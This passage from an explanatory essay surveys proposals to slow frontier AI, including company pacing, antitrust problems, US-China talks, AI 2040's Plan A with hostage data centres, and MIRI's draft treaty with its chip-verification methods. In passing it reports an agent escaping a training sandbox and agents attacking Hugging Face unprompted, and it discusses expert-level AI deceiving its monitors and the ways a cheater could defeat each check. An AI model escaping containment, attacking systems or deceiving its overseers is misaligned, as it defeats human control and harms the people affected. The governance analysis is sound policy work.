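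Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, objects that the companies' calls for pacing are self-interested. There are reasons to suspect this. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Companies also advertise their products by describing how powerful they are, and may favour their own interests when they help to write the rules.

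But the details don't all favour the leading companies. A waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a limit on perplexity would hold back the leaders while others caught up. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. A rule that is cheap for large companies and expensive for small ones would be a clearer sign of self-interest, and lengthy risk assessments might be such a rule. But a company can benefit from a rule that also makes everyone safer, so it is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check that the company follows it.

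### The law against agreeing to slow down

Even companies that sincerely want to slow down may break the law by doing so together. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers are likely to pay more for less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

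Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. The Associated Press reports that he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of a group of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but would have liked guidance from regulators.

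A company that slows down on its own initiative takes much less legal risk than one that agrees with its rivals to do so, which may explain some of the careful wording. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could "individually" use, each adopting common limits for itself. But the companies' main reason for not slowing down is that they can't rely on the others to do the same. Firmer promises to each other would give them more reassurance, but would also look more like the agreement that the subscribers allege.

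Legislation would avoid this, because companies can obey the same law without agreeing with one another. It would also bind companies that didn't want to slow down. But an American law can't bind a Chinese company, so it doesn't answer the oldest objection to pacing.

### Slowing down without China

The objection to slowing down is that China will catch up or win. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is compute, not a lead of a few months in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the work, chips increasingly replace workers, so the country with more chips effectively has more researchers and can run more experiments.

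Some rough arithmetic supports this. If China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, American companies under a 15 per cent cap could still use 0.15 × 9, or 1.35 units, for research on capabilities, which is more than China could use if it devoted every chip to research. But several companies would share those 1.35 units. If four of them had equal shares, each would have about 0.34 units, and a Chinese government that pooled its country's chips in one project could use more compute than any of them. Parrack considers this possibility, and also that export controls on chips might fail.

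Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of more capable American models, a method known as distillation. They also have opportunities to steal American models and methods. If American models were less capable, Chinese developers would have less to copy. This seems right while China is behind, but the effect would shrink as China caught up.

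Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead by maintaining export controls, and he supports three bills intended to restrain China, including one on chip security. Lifland worries less about China winning during a short slowdown than about the United States being unable to slow down for longer. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. So pacing by one country may be possible and still not provide enough time.

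### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Two meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2026 produced the first steps towards Amodei's global coordination. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei praised the channel in his second essay.

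An incident channel could be valuable even if the two governments agreed on nothing else. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. If similar agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese government computers, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an American attack. A quick, credible explanation would help, especially if each country was already watching for signs of sabotage.

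The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November and gave different accounts of what they had decided. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

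Unwritten promises can work, as the nuclear testing moratorium of 1960 and the withdrawals of short-range weapons in 1991 suggest. But other countries could detect a test. Nobody outside an army can easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or just approved it, so this promise would be hard to verify even if the two leaders had written it down. They would also need to agree on what counts as a military decision and how much a person must do to be involved in it.

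Neither government has announced any limit on what it may build, but the dialogue could still be used to negotiate one. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States use it to write joint guidelines with China on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare methods of verification. In September Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards among countries. These are reasonable beginnings, and nuclear arms talks also began long before the treaties. But in the 1960s satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles before they had agreed on a number, and there is no equally good way to observe a rival's AI research.

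### Threatening trade

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have suggested that a country could push the talks along by threatening to restrict trade with a rival that refuses to slow its AI development. The proposal, often called trade throttling, is meant to lead to a deal in which both countries slow down and trade continues.

Threatening to restrict trade has some advantages over threatening sabotage. A government can restrict trade gradually and restore it when the other side cooperates. It doesn't have to attack the territory of a nuclear power or find a hidden project in time to stop it. But trade threats still require verification, because a government would have to know that its rival was still racing before punishing it. Trade restrictions are also expensive for the country that imposes them. China could retaliate by withholding materials and manufactured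 parts that American industry needs.

Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The worse the deal is for China, the more damage the United States would have to threaten, and to accept for itself. For example, if China values winning the race at 100 and an acceptable mutual slowdown at 20, it would prefer the slowdown only if racing meant losing trade it values at more than 80. If the deal instead left China permanently behind and exposed to whatever the leader later decided to do with superintelligence, China might value the deal at −30, and the loss would have to exceed 130. These numbers are invented, and the calculation unrealistically assumes that China would certainly win if it raced.

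This is awkward for most of the American proposals. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, and Parrack recommends pacing partly because the United States could keep its advantage in compute. Both positions make a slowdown easier for Washington to accept, but China may see them as an offer of permanent second place, much as the Soviet Union saw the stages of the Baruch Plan. If the United States won't sell China advanced chips whatever China does, it can't offer them in exchange for restraint.

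An equal deal would instead be hard for American leaders to accept, since they would have to let China catch up or agree to a limit that both countries could reach. They might accept one if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared China. They might also prefer it to a race they expected to lose, but by then China would have less reason to agree.

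## AI 2040's Plan A: a verified slowdown backed by mutual vulnerability

The most detailed proposal for an equal deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, open their AI data centres to each other's inspectors, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders in the meantime. To discourage anyone from leaving the deal, each side builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them. The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't expect it to happen.

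### A recommendation written as a story

The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast in which the race to superintelligence ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but it describes what the group thinks governments should do. The group chose this form because they think most AI policies no longer seem workable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

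The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains its ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan assumes that the American government makes only good decisions and that other countries behave as they normally would, which includes trying to undermine the United States when that looks worthwhile.

AI 2040's authors acknowledge how much Plan A assumes. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors put its chance at between 3 and 15 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the group, give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. Friedman objects that a story can't test a policy if it takes for granted the political change the policy needs. That is a fair criticism of the scenario as an account of how governments would come to sign the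 deal, but the scenario can still help to show whether the deal would last once signed.

### The deal from 2029 to 2040

At the start of the deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its compute and all new training stops while the governments negotiate. Companies can keep serving customers with their existing models.

The two governments then take control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can check that every new chip goes to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records should lead to most of the others. AI 2040 expects the governments to find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country check that the monitoring equipment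 is working and nobody has tampered with it.

Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. Friedman is less confident about the schedule. According to the project's own assessment, work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. The scenario nevertheless has a worldwide system running in about three years.

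In the story, the same companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba, resume training in January 2030 and can still sell what they build. But their models must stay below a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

Plan A's slowdown is slow only relative to what its authors expect otherwise, which is superintelligence in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". People living through the scenario would still see rapid change. The economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and countries later agree to let their economies no more than double each year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend".

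In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities, at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment. Because the systems might themselves be misaligned, companies keep them in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch what they do. Alexander acknowledges that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before anyone builds one. Around 2040, when researchers are very confident in their methods, governments give aligned AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

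### Publishing the research

AI 2040 proposes making all frontier AI research public. Companies would publish their models' designs, training methods and alignment work. Customers' conversations and the models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, would stay private.

This transparency is meant to calm the race, much as counting missiles did. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that developers can take care over safety without worrying that someone else is cutting corners to get ahead. Publication also makes a discovery less profitable, since competitors can use it too, and helps them catch up. The authors predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

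One drawback of openness is that dangerous methods would be public too. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and yelling, Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. Anyone who later broke the deal could use the published research.

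A reader of the announcement wanted the opposite policy, with penalties for researchers who share advanced ideas. One of the authors replied, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's post, that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but didn't rule it out. The case for restrictions depends largely on whether somebody discovers a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, because publishing it would be disastrous and inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough.

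The telephone call also shows how little the plan includes on settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid deciding everything by bargaining power, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. One of the plan's authors answered that they had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement improved on the present. It probably does, but a government would be reluctant to give a rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing what would happen between a complaint and an attack.

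### Data centres as hostages

If the deal lasted several years and then broke down, the world would have far more compute than in 2029, and the new race would be much faster. AI 2040 therefore proposes that in that case both sides lose the data centres they have built since the deal began, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy the chips there to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. Each country would keep in storage, out of the other's reach, roughly as much compute as it had before the deal. A government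 that left the deal would therefore have to race with its old chips, after losing much of the economy it had built on the new ones.

The ABM Treaty kept both superpowers exposed to retaliation. Plan A similarly leaves data centres open to attack, so that neither country can break the deal and expect to keep its new chips. Air defences around an American data centre in Mongolia would look as threatening to China as a national missile shield looked to Soviet planners, even if the Americans built them only out of fear of an attack.

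But Cold War strategists wanted cities to be exposed and weapons to be well protected. Under Plan A, the exposed data centres are valuable to the economy and could also produce a decisive weapon. Friedman therefore expects governments to feel that they must use the data centres before they lose them.

Either side would gain little by bombing the other's data centres first, because the other could switch off the attacker's chips in return. Each would be more tempted to begin recursive self-improvement in secret and try to finish before anyone could respond.

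### How much warning would there be?

Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the new data centres to flammable buildings next to a fire. He calculates from Plan A's projections that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040.

If ten times as much compute makes recursive self-improvement *r* times as fast, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 365/*r*² days with 100 times as much compute and 365/*r*⁴ days with 10,000 times as much. Davidson uses 5 for *r*. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make the process 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. The table applies all four values to increases in compute.

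| Value of *r* | Time needed in 2033 | Time needed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

Nobody has seen anything like this happen, so the figures for 2040 are especially speculative. Something other than compute might also slow the process. But even the slowest figure for 2040 would leave the other side very little time to detect a violation, agree on what it meant and act. A nuclear power can detect a missile launch by radar, but governments would have to infer secret AI research from monitoring equipment that millions of expert-level AI systems might be trying to deceive.

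Davidson's biggest worry is that the other side would choose not to retaliate. The United States doesn't launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would attack in return. The same reasoning suggests that China wouldn't destroy American data centres, even after a violation, because it would then lose its own. To stop the Americans from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy their new chip factories and robots, and accept the loss of its own. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy in both countries.

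China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent, so the American advantage is less than two to one. The stored chips reflect the balance before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent and China 8 per cent. Destroying everything else would therefore restore an American advantage of ten to one. This should discourage China from cheating, but it also makes China's threat to punish American cheating less believable. An American president who regretted letting China catch up might see some benefit in the deal breaking down.

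The "continue" messages help with this problem, because a government could carry out its threat by not sending the next one. They wouldn't help if the cheater had secretly disabled the switch. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems decide to bomb data centres without human approval. That would be faster, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. It would also contradict the agreement that, according to Bessent, the two leaders reached in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions.

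A third major AI power would complicate the deal further. If that power were Europe and it had data centres near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, and Europe and China could break the deal together.

Davidson would instead begin by stopping the growth of compute and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. This has drawbacks, because software leaks more easily to hidden projects and extra compute makes it easier to build models whose reasoning people can read. But governments could add data centres later if they needed to, while under Plan A they would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. This is a strong argument, since nobody yet knows whether the threat of destruction would work. Larsen also thinks a version that relied mainly on limiting compute might be easier to enforce.

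### Hidden chips and a deal that decays

Plan A assumes that governments will cheat, and its schedule depends on how long a cheating government would need to reach a decisive advantage. AI 2040 estimates that China would need more than a decade if it hid the 1.5 per cent of its chips that inspectors couldn't find.

Larsen's estimate helps explain why a project with so few chips would progress so slowly. Suppose recursive self-improvement would take one year with all of a project's compute. If each tenfold cut in compute makes it 6 times slower, a project with 1.5 per cent of that compute would take about 26 years. Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8 gives about 10 to 44 years. This calculation is much cruder than AI 2040's own model, but it gives a similar impression.

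The estimate becomes far less reassuring if the hidden project steals a good model. Under the scenario's default assumptions, the step from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence takes only two months. This is why the plan needs strong security and would ban companies from releasing the weights of new frontier models. Larsen says the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and remains very uncertain. The scenario also assumes that governments can agree on whether their protections against theft work. If they couldn't, they would have to keep training paused.

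AI 2040 is even less confident that the deal would last. Friedman reports that it puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6 per cent annually, and the deal would have about a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20 years in good condition and a 4 per cent chance of lasting 50. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, since a deal might become stronger with practice or weaker as technology changed.

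Plan A might not prevent catastrophe even if governments carried it out. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15 per cent. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but still thinks every alternative is worse.

### A slow climb or a full stop

The scenario compares Plan A with four other plans, B, C, D and S. Plans B, C and D are ways the United States might respond to superintelligence, or fail to, and Plan D is the race. One of the scenario's authors, replying to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argued that Plan A would spread frontier AI among more companies and countries than Plans B, C or D would, and let the public see much more of how companies train it.

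Plan S, a global shutdown, is a closer rival. The authors call it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Larsen lists it with three other plans that could compete with theirs:

| Plan | What would happen | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Companies in many countries advance slowly under a shared ceiling | Pacing, backed by mutual vulnerability |
| Plan S | All frontier progress stops for at least a few years | Prohibition until conditions are met |
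| Domestic first | The United States regulates its own companies, and seeks a deal later if it needs one | Pacing by one country |
| GPU arms control | Countries limit how many AI chips they own or add | Pacing by limiting compute |
| CERN for AI | One international project works at the frontier, and others stay well behind | International monopoly |

AI 2040's main objection to Plan S is that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and return the world to a dangerous race. If a shutdown failed after three years, researchers would have had those years to think, but only with the AI systems that existed at the start. If Plan A failed at the same point, better systems would already have helped with alignment, and perhaps with making the deal more stable.

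Alexander gives several other reasons not to wait too long. Hidden projects would keep making progress. Chips and algorithms would improve until a computer the size of a university's could train a dangerous system, and inspectors can't find every computer of that size. Advanced AI might also help prevent pandemics or nuclear war, so a long delay would be dangerous too.

But a 48 per cent risk of decay also counts against Plan A. A failed shutdown would leave the world with roughly the compute it had at the start, plus any chips that factories had kept making, while a failed Plan A could leave it with 100 or 10,000 times as much. AI 2040's preference for Plan A over a shutdown therefore depends heavily on whether the two sides would destroy their new data centres. It also depends on whether researchers can safely get useful work from AI systems as capable as the best human experts. If those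 systems deceived their supervisors, or weren't much help with alignment, developing them would have added danger for little gain.

AI 2040 acknowledges most of this. It says people should prefer Plan S if they expect a deal to be stable and doubt that more capable AI would help with safety early on. It also favours versions of Plan S that stop development for several years and then resume it. So the practical disagreement is partly about when to resume and who would have to show that resuming was safe. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would keep the halt in place until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

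### Who would gain from the deal?

Friedman's main objection is that verifying compliance with the deal doesn't make the deal worth keeping. Two governments may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about which should be ahead. Plan A attracts China by letting it see American research and catch up, which would make the plan hard for Washington to accept. Inspections also wouldn't settle whether either government should stay in the deal after its leaders or the balance of power had changed.

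*AI 2040* argues that China would accept the deal because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China believes it is losing. The reviewer estimated that Chinese AI companies were only about eight months behind, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. An *AI 2040* author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That may be true, but it means that whichever country is ahead will be harder to persuade.

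Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party controls to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. The American president would have to win over Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres. Canada, Mongolia and Taiwan would have demands too.

Supporters' best answer is that the deal would benefit the American government even without giving it an advantage over China. The government would be less likely to lose control of AI, and a few executives or a future president would be less likely to use AI to take control of the country. Kokotajlo points out that a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator, but couldn't easily use nuclear weapons that way. This gives Americans a reason to accept an equal deal that they never had with nuclear weapons, though it won't persuade leaders who expect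 to hold that power themselves.

The deal would also leave China stronger if it broke down. Davidson worries that China would have caught up in research and perhaps in chip technology, and that its industrial strength might then let it dominate. China could therefore gain by complying for several years and then leaving, without hiding any chips. The threat to destroy the new data centres matters more against this strategy than inspections, because inspectors would find nothing wrong until China left.

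Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Kokotajlo has also moved somewhat towards gradual steps. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

### What the monitors could see

Many readers complained that tracking all AI chips would create a surveillance state. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and warehouses register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. Home computers wouldn't need a licence, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. If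 production of these devices doubled, governments might have to tax them or require chips that can't train AI.

Plan A deals well with the chips themselves, but it doesn't fully deal with the data that passes through them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that *AI 2040* expects almost everyone to run their business and political life through AI, in data centres where governments would have physical access to the traffic. The plan promises that some systems will keep no record of conversations, but it guarantees this for at most 100,000 high-end chips' worth of compute, while allowing 100 billion chips' worth without that guarantee. If companies used both allowances in full, the guaranteed private share would be about one-millionth.

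One of the authors replied that Plan A would still work with much more private use and without the ban on releasing weights. Those changes would make it considerably more attractive. Alexander, who supports the plan, worries that a government might adopt the ban on releasing weights but not the requirement to publish research. That would give a few companies and officials more control over AI, without the openness that the plan relies on to limit that control.

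### It still ends in superintelligence

Some critics object much less to the timing of a handover to AI than to the handover itself. They think that people don't know how to control a superintelligence, and that AI systems good enough to do alignment research are already too dangerous. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, notes that Plan A predicts a handover in 2040 but seems to avoid calling it wise.

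Kokotajlo answers that 2040 isn't a deadline. Plan A lets the pause at expert-level AI continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, and he isn't sure that a decade would be enough. Alexander thinks that once trustworthy AI systems controlled the most dangerous weapons, there would be little reason to hurry, and the final step could wait until 2100. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that going slower would be better if possible.

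An indefinite pause, however, would need the stability that AI 2040 doubts a shutdown could achieve. When the pause began, AI systems would already be as capable as the best human experts, and there would be enough compute to reach superintelligence within weeks or days. A government that decided in 2036 that alignment was too hard would find it much harder to stop than one that decided in 2029.

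## A treaty to forbid superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt AI development before AI can automate it. In November 2025 four of them published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid superintelligence everywhere, ban large training runs and much AI research, and put most of the world's AI chips under inspection, with the United States and China in charge. People could keep using existing AI systems. The ban would have no end date and might have to last for decades. The researchers admit that governments aren't yet willing to sign anything like it.

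### From a six-month pause to a ban

Earlier calls for a halt were more limited. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading lab paused.

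In 2024 ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposed banning superintelligence for 20 years. It also proposed banning AI systems that improve other AI systems, so that nobody could reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. Governments would use those 20 years to build international institutions that could keep AI under control.

The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is much shorter and doesn't specify how many years a ban should last. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it. The ban would therefore continue if scientists had solved the technical problem but the public didn't want superintelligence.

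In December 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders called instead for a moratorium on building AI data centres. That would slow the growth of compute but let companies train new models on the chips they already had. He and Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI and co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, both called for a stop again in September 2026.

| Call | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
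| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence, and AI that improves AI | 20 years |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Superintelligence, large training runs, and research that leads towards it | Until the dangers are under control, possibly decades |

The 2023 letter asked developers to pause until a set date. The bans in the Statement and the draft treaty would end only when certain conditions were met, so either could last forever if nobody learns to control superintelligence.

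### Where the draft draws the line

Each member of the treaty would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that capability or reliably predict it before training.

The draft therefore relies on limits that inspectors can measure. It treats any unauthorised training above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme treated private uranium mines in much the same way.

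The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. The draft uses the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, as a unit of computing power.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
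| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping chips together with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much. The researchers set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they think setting a limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

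The chip limit follows from the training limits. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If training used half of that capacity, which is optimistic, 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. At that rate, a small group with unmonitored chips could break the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP fairly easily, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to break the upper limit of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would own that many.

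### Why the draft bans research

That calculation holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the two-year run on 16 chips would take eight months after one year of progress, 81 days after two, 27 days after three and 9 days after four. To keep up, the treaty's inspectors would have to lower the chip limit from 16 to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years, and eventually they would have to inspect home computers.

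Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the ordinary rate.

The draft treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also forbid research on better AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and methods that spread a training run across many sites. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish such research. A new international office would sort it into work governments must monitor and work they must prevent. Research on drugs, climate models or medical diagnosis could continue as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

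To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the forbidden research, track their jobs, and place auditors inside former AI labs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They suggest paying these people to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

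The restriction on research is probably the weakest part of the draft treaty. The researchers concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without any intelligence agency noticing. A scientist improving a medical model may also discover a method that works for every model, and an inspector would struggle to tell in advance which kind of research it was.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best-known statement of MIRI's case for a ban. A discussion under *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* raises the worry that a ban on publishing would make an underground lab more likely to win the race, and would deprive that lab of other people's safety research. The objection about safety research is hard to answer, because the draft treaty allows safety work but much of that work also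 makes AI more capable. The objection about the race is less convincing, because an underground lab would have few chips, few colleagues and no new papers to learn from.

### Who would decide

An Executive Council would run the treaty. It would start with the United States and China and could add other members. Its decisions would have to be unanimous, which gives both leading countries a veto and settles the voting question that the MAGIC proposal left open. A technical body would organise inspections, and its head could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. Countries outside the Council would mostly follow rules that the United States and China had written. In return, they could own large groups of AI chips under supervision and buy new ones.

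A member that suspected another could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and it could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the Council would have to agree unanimously to each inspection, and the accused country would have to approve the inspectors. As written, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory.

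The draft treaty's inspection rule reverses the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council objects. The rule would be easy to rewrite, but it would perhaps be harder to get either the United States or China to accept the new version. The draft partly compensates for the rule by letting the two countries spy on each other's AI work and giving both of them everything the technical body learns.

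### Checking the chips

Members would have 120 days to move all their larger groups of chips to declared sites. Data centres with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The limit is 16. Inspectors looking for anything too small for spies to detect would depend on sales records, informers and the police of the country they were inspecting. The police would be little help if their own government were cheating. The draft would offer asylum to informers and their families.

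New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, although China is developing its own suppliers.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the possible methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which they wrote for MIRI a year before the draft treaty.

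| Method | What it would reveal or prevent | How ready it was in 2024 | How a cheater might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person and leaving cameras | Chips leaving a declared site | Could start immediately | Use chips that nobody declared |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips in the wrong place | Needs more secure chips | Extract the chip's secret key and fake the reports |
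| Measuring power use | Training disguised as other work | Difficult against a capable government | Make training look like ordinary use |
| Logs of each chip's work, which inspectors partly re-run | Work missing from the log | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Hide the run in the hours nobody checks |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevents large runs across several groups | Needs only small changes to existing equipment | Train in ways that need less communication |
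| A secure processor beside each chip | Work that differs from the owner's declaration | Less than two years to design and test one version | Tamper with the processor |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and hidden chips | Governments already use them | Frighten or isolate the staff |

The slow connections seem especially promising because they exploit a physical difference between training a model and using it. When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to all of its numbers. For a model with 100 billion two-byte numbers, one set of corrections takes 200 gigabytes, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. A connection could therefore carry millions of answers to customers and still be far too slow for ordinary training across several groups of chips. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the company's code.

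Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, threatens both this method and the chip limit. If a government hid 100 groups of 16 chips and connected them perfectly, the chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. Real connections would greatly slow them, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that even data centres with 5,000 chips could be combined for a large run, so inspectors couldn't ignore smaller data centres. The draft therefore specifically bans research on distributed training.

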